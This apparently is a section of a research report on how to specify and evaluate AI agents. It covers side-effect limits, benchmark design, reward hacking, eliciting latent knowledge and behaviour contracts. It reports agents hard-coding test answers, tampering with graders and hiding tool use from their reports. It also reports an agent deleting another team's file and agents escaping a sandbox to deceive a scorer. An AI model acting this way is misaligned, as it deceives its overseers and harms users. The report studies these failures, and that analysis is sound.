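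Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine whether it is harmful. An agent can't take back an email, but most emails are harmless. *Can You Undo It?* therefore treats reversibility as an addition to checks on severity and permission.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change the user did not authorise as a side effect. Across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models, agents made such changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks with traps. These tasks are far more relevant to working agents than the sushi gridworld. However, somebody has to specify for each task what the user allowed, which the original research on side effects hoped to avoid.

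### A limit relative to doing nothing

An engineer could write the limit that Ammann suggests for ARIA, on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, in at least two ways. Let *H*(plan) mean that a blackout happens under the controller's plan, and *H*(∅) that one happens if the controller does nothing:

- **Added risk:** P(*H*(plan)) − P(*H*(∅)) ≤ δ
- **Caused harm:** P(*H*(plan) and not *H*(∅)) ≤ δ

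The choice matters in the medical example. If death is the harmful outcome, both treatments lower the risk from 50% to 20%, so both meet the limit on added risk even if δ is 0. But only Treatment 1 meets a 5% limit on caused harm. Likewise, if the chance of a blackout is 2% with or without the controller's plan, the added risk is 0, but the chance that the plan causes a blackout could be anything from 0 to 2%.

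Engineers can compare estimates of added risk with records of past blackouts. To calculate caused harm, they have to trust the world model's estimate of what would have happened on the same day. Added risk is probably good enough for a grid if blackouts affect everyone equally. But if the controller moves a 2% risk from one town to another, the total stays the same, and the second town would want its own limit.

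Neither formula handles harm that would have happened anyway. If a storm is about to cut the power and the controller mistakenly cuts it an hour earlier, there is a blackout either way, so under these formulas the mistake adds no risk and causes no harm. To count the earlier blackout as harm, the specification would have to record when the power failed, not only whether it did.

Doing nothing may also stop being a sensible baseline once the controller is running the grid. If an idle controller would lead to a blackout 90% of the time, a plan that leads to a blackout 50% of the time easily meets the limit on added risk. Comparing the plan with what human operators would do seems better. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Kosoy, in which the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

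If the baseline is doing nothing, a controller that never acts meets both limits for any δ, even if it could have prevented the blackout. The specification therefore also has to require the controller to keep the power on.

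## Judging AI agents by results or by steps

People who test AI agents would like to judge them simply, by their results. They give an agent a task in a simulated environment, let it choose its own method, and then check what it changed. The alternative is to judge the steps it took.

### Comparing databases

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind for customer service. The agent can read and change the records of a shop or an airline, and must follow a policy document. A language model plays the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more, and she wants to know both amounts. The right result is to return the bottle, which saves $54.04, because the exchange would save only $41.64.

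To pass, the agent must leave the database exactly as the correct changes would, and its messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up records in any order and otherwise word its replies in any way. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls the database comparison final-state evaluation.

Because the whole database has to match, an agent that also cancelled another customer's order would fail. The comparison therefore works as a frame condition on the whole database, without anyone having to list what must stay the same. It can also catch mistakes in procedure. *𝜏³-Bench*, a 2026 successor from the same company, Sierra, adds a simulated bank where success depends on changes such as opening a dispute or freezing a card. Sierra explains that in one of its tasks, skipping a step or taking steps in the wrong order leaves the database wrong.

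Other mistakes go undetected. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but Yao and colleagues pointed out that an agent could skip this step and still pass. The text search is also weak, since an agent that swapped the two amounts would mislead Davis and still pass. τ-bench supports extra checks on actions, but according to *A Matter of TASTE*, these don't count towards the main score in most tasks. A rival benchmark, ToolSandbox, does check the agent's steps. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) lists ToolSandbox's targets as intermediate and final milestones and forbidden events.

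Final-state evaluation also requires each task to have exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues tried to write each customer's instructions to meet this requirement, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have more than one correct final state. τ-bench's customers are also simulated, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes simulated users as unreliable proxies for human ones.

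A single success may be luck, so Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter score, pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks but passed all eight attempts on only about 25% of the tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61^8, about 2%, so the agent was evidently dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. By 2026, leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the original tasks at the first attempt.

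### Tests that required a function's name

Many different programs can fix the same bug, so testers run tests on an agent's code instead of comparing it with one correct version. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests from the original fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

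| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests required implementation details that the description did not state | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests required features that the description did not ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| **Total** | 82 | 59.4% |

The 49 tasks in the first row could reject correct solutions. The description of one task asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to use the type hints in the code. The original programmer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that chose any other name failed before any test checked a diagram. The tests show implementation bias because they can accept one program and reject another even though no user could tell the two apart.

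OpenAI picked tasks that a model had struggled with, so faults are probably less common in the other 362. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

A pass on tests like these is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included details of the release that introduced the parameter, so it solved the task partly from memory.

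OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some again have overly strict tests, while others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers chose thin tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Both faults probably arise because programmers write tests for the change they have just made. Those tests may require details specific to that change and omit inputs that only a different, worse fix would get wrong.

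### Passing the check without doing the job

Tests that check too little do more harm when an agent searches for ways to pass them. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal specification, or the check used in its place, without achieving what its author wanted. When the check supplies the agent's training reward, researchers call this reward hacking, though many now use the two terms interchangeably. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

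The standard example is a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players by about 20% on average, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

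Today's agents do much the same with software tests. If a test for a sorting program uses the input [3, 1, 2], an agent can write a program that returns [1, 2, 3] for that input and does nothing useful for any other. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often hard-code answers like this or tamper with the tests, sometimes while reasoning explicitly about fooling the grader.

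Any check can pass without the desired effect, because every check measures a proxy for that effect, such as the program's output on a few inputs, the rows of a database, or a customer's rating. The risk depends on how much the proxy can differ from the effect. In τ-bench, the record of a return is nearly the same thing as the return, but passing a handful of tests is much weaker evidence that a program works.

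Telling agents which proxy their work will be judged by seems to be enough to make some of them cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated.

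Testers can make cheating harder. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or changing the function that does the scoring. In these tests, simple protections lowered the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, with no loss of honest successes. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder ones. Testers can also have a language model read the agent's work to detect cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found such a judge highly effective in clear cases, while additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

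### When the result is real but proves nothing

An agent sometimes achieves the stated result without showing the ability the test was meant to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability by asking models to find hidden strings, called flags, in simulated computer systems. If a model finds a flag by using a prohibited shortcut, the institute learns little about the model's skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. NIST, the American standards institute, has found a related problem it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates.

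Some of this comes from vague instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. Astra then played five games without using the engine. Five games is a small sample, but if the definition had made no difference, the chance of the five engine-free games all being the ones played with the definition would have been one in 53,130.

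Better wording won't remove the whole problem. Astra's final output didn't disclose the engine in any of the 20 games, which is harder to excuse than using it. MIRI also reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even when they mention it in their reasoning.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, nominally achieves a goal while defeating its purpose, or oversteps a limit on what it may do.

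| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the order of neighbouring models means little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, so capable agents need not cheat at these rates.

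The definition is broader than specification gaming. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams use to build their software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check of free space would have correctly shown that the agent freed the space, but the way it did so was wrong. A rate that combines such cases with tampering doesn't show which of the two a model is prone to.

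Agents that game a check can also do harm outside the test. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains why a better sensor, the natural remedy for a poor proxy, might not be enough for a very capable system.

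"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. The system searches through many plans, and people approve those whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. Keeping the diamond safe produces such a video, but so does letting a thief take it and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. People would approve either plan because they judge the video, not whether the diamond is there. A second camera would rule out the plan with the picture, but the search could still find one that fools both cameras.

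The predictor may well contain the missing information. To forecast the video after a theft, it probably has to represent the picture and the empty stand behind it, and this information is called its latent knowledge. The researchers therefore considered training a second network, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" from the predictor's internal state. People would supply the training answers for situations simple enough that they could be sure.

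Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They agree whenever people judge correctly, as in all the training examples, and disagree only when the cameras would fool people, so more examples of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. The report considers ways to favour the first, honest reporter, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and for each way describes a conceivable case in which it would fail.

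The vault is a thought experiment, and its worst cases may never arise, but KelpDAO's attackers had a similar aim when they sent correct data to the monitoring tools and false data to the verifier. The proposed solution is also odd for anyone who wants to specify effects, because a requirement about a diamond would depend on a specification of internal behaviour, namely that the reporter gives the answer that the predictor represents.

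### Why steps matter

The build cache shows why someone might prefer to specify steps. A tester could have checked whether the other team could still build its software, but only after the file was gone. Other harms take much longer to appear. If an agent writes encryption code that reuses a nonce, people may not notice until an eavesdropper has read the messages.

The deletion would have been wrong even if the other team hadn't needed the file, because the file wasn't the agent's to delete. Users seem to care about this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access, but only 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the figures don't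 show how often agents misbehave. But they suggest that a benchmark that checks only whether the task succeeded will miss much of what annoys people.

Checking an agent's steps also allows a person or a monitor to stop an action before it takes effect. A call to delete a file, for example, is only a request until some other software carries it out. A check on results can detect the deletion only after it has happened.

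On the other hand, nobody can write down all the right steps beforehand. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The agent chooses its steps as it goes, based on the goal and what it finds. A specification that prescribed the steps would reject good solutions, as the pyreverse tests did.

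### Feedback on answers and on reasoning

The same choice comes up in training. Outcome supervision rewards a model when its final answer is right, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step of its reasoning. The difference matters when a wrong method produces a right answer. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid, since crossing out both threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4. Outcome supervision would reward the answer for 16/64 as fully as one reached by simplifying the fraction properly.

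Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on results with feedback on steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). On school-level problems, both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on results needed far less labelling. In the best earlier system, 14.0% of the solutions with right answers contained a mistake in the reasoning. The researchers reduced this to 3.4%, but found that doing so required either feedback on steps or a learned grader that imitated such feedback.

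A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a clearer advantage for process supervision. The researchers used harder, competition-style problems and collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a grader picked one. The grader trained on steps picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Because the two graders had been trained on different sets of solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison with matched data, and process supervision did better there too.

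Developers nevertheless turned to judging outcomes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It had tried grading steps but gave three reasons for stopping: it is hard to define a step, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a model trained against a learned grader starts to exploit it. DeepSeek still thought step graders useful for choosing among finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. The two findings are compatible because a grader is much less likely to be exploited when it only picks among solutions than when it is used to train the model that produces them.

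The newest evidence, which concerns cheating more than arithmetic, supports DeepSeek's last reason. Some developers use a monitor to read what a model does in training and penalise any cheating it finds. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. Their alternative is to train only a separate set of weights when the monitor flags a cheat, and to remove those weights after training. This could prevent even cheats that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors. If it works at a larger scale, developers could judge a model's steps without rewarding steps that only look good.

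### When the judge of steps is wrong

To judge an AI agent by its steps, a supervisor has to recognise a good step before seeing the result. In the second game of their 2016 match, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators thought was a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. A supervisor who judged each move with the commentators' knowledge would have trained the program not to play it. Judging by results would only have required seeing who won. This difference matters more as AI systems become better than their supervisors.

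An agent's stated reasoning may also not be what led to its action. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. These models are now old, but the problem remains. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model's reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, so a monitor searching for one would have missed the other 28%.

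This objection applies only to written reasoning, which is internal behaviour or at best a partial account of it. A tool call is interface behaviour, and a log records it whatever the agent writes. The chess engine, for example, appeared in the list of commands but not in Astra's reports. Rules about steps are therefore much safer when they concern what the agent does rather than what it appears to think.

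### Contracts for agents

Several proposals from 2026 try to write such rules as contracts, an idea that descends from Hoare's preconditions and postconditions. Some concern only results. For example, *Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents on 224 office tasks using "state-diff contracts", which concern the difference between the software's state before and after the agent's work.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, combines results with steps. A behaviour contract in this scheme has five parts:

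- the context, including who is asking and what evidence the agent must have
- the request
- a class of acceptable outcomes, any of which will do
- a procedure for grading what the agent did
- limits on cost and time, along with absolute prohibitions

Accepting a whole class of outcomes avoids the fault in the pyreverse tests. The prohibitions rule out certain means. In Song's main example, an agent that decides whether to publish product reviews may not alter what a customer wrote, however good the result.

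The contract also controls how the agent gets from evidence to a conclusion. If an agent asks a database how much room a warehouse has and gets no response, it must not treat this as zero. It must report that the evidence is missing or pass the decision to a person. A similar distinction might have helped the designers of the A320's interlock, whose computer treated the lack of a signal from the left landing gear as proof that the aircraft was still flying.

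Song's "outcomes" are the ways an agent can finish, by resolving the request, declining to answer or referring the matter to somebody. Most of these are not effects in this report's sense. The contract has a line for the intended business outcome, but the acceptance criteria cover only the numbered rules, which don't include that line. An agent could therefore satisfy its contract on every review even if customers ended up misled.

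For safety rules, Song requires success in every one of *k* trials but leaves *k* open. The choice of *k* matters because an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of passing all eight trials when *k* is eight. Song has not tested the method in a controlled experiment, and credits an earlier proposal, Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, with stronger evidence. By Song's account, its contracts consist of preconditions, invariants, governance policies and ways to recover from a violation, and software enforces them as the agent runs. The contracts mainly limit what the agent may do on the way to its goal.

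Most work in this area also emphasises an agent's steps. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent's run as a log of events and specifications as formulas about the log. Much of the recent research it discusses concerns improper actions. Most of its examples do too, such as a rule that an agent must authenticate a customer before retrieving an order. A few examples concern effects, including one that limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

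They also show that a log can miss harmful actions. Suppose a log records only the emails an agent reads and sends, and the rule is to answer every message from a certain sender. An agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then answers has obeyed the rule, and the log has no entry for the leak. Even a complete record can be ambiguous. If an agent hands a file to a sub-agent, the log might show the first agent releasing the file either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. A rule against taking a file already in use could hold in the first case and fail in the second.

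One of their remedies is to forbid everything that the contract does not expressly allow. The leak would then be a violation even though nobody had anticipated it. But the agent would also be barred from useful actions that nobody had anticipated, which may be acceptable for answering email but much less so for open-ended work.

Under another of their example rules, an agent cannot delete a resource it does not own. This rule would have stopped the agent before it deleted the other team's file in the build cache. But the rule depends on how ownership is recorded. If the cache listed every team as an owner of everything in it, the agent could have deleted the file without breaking the rule.
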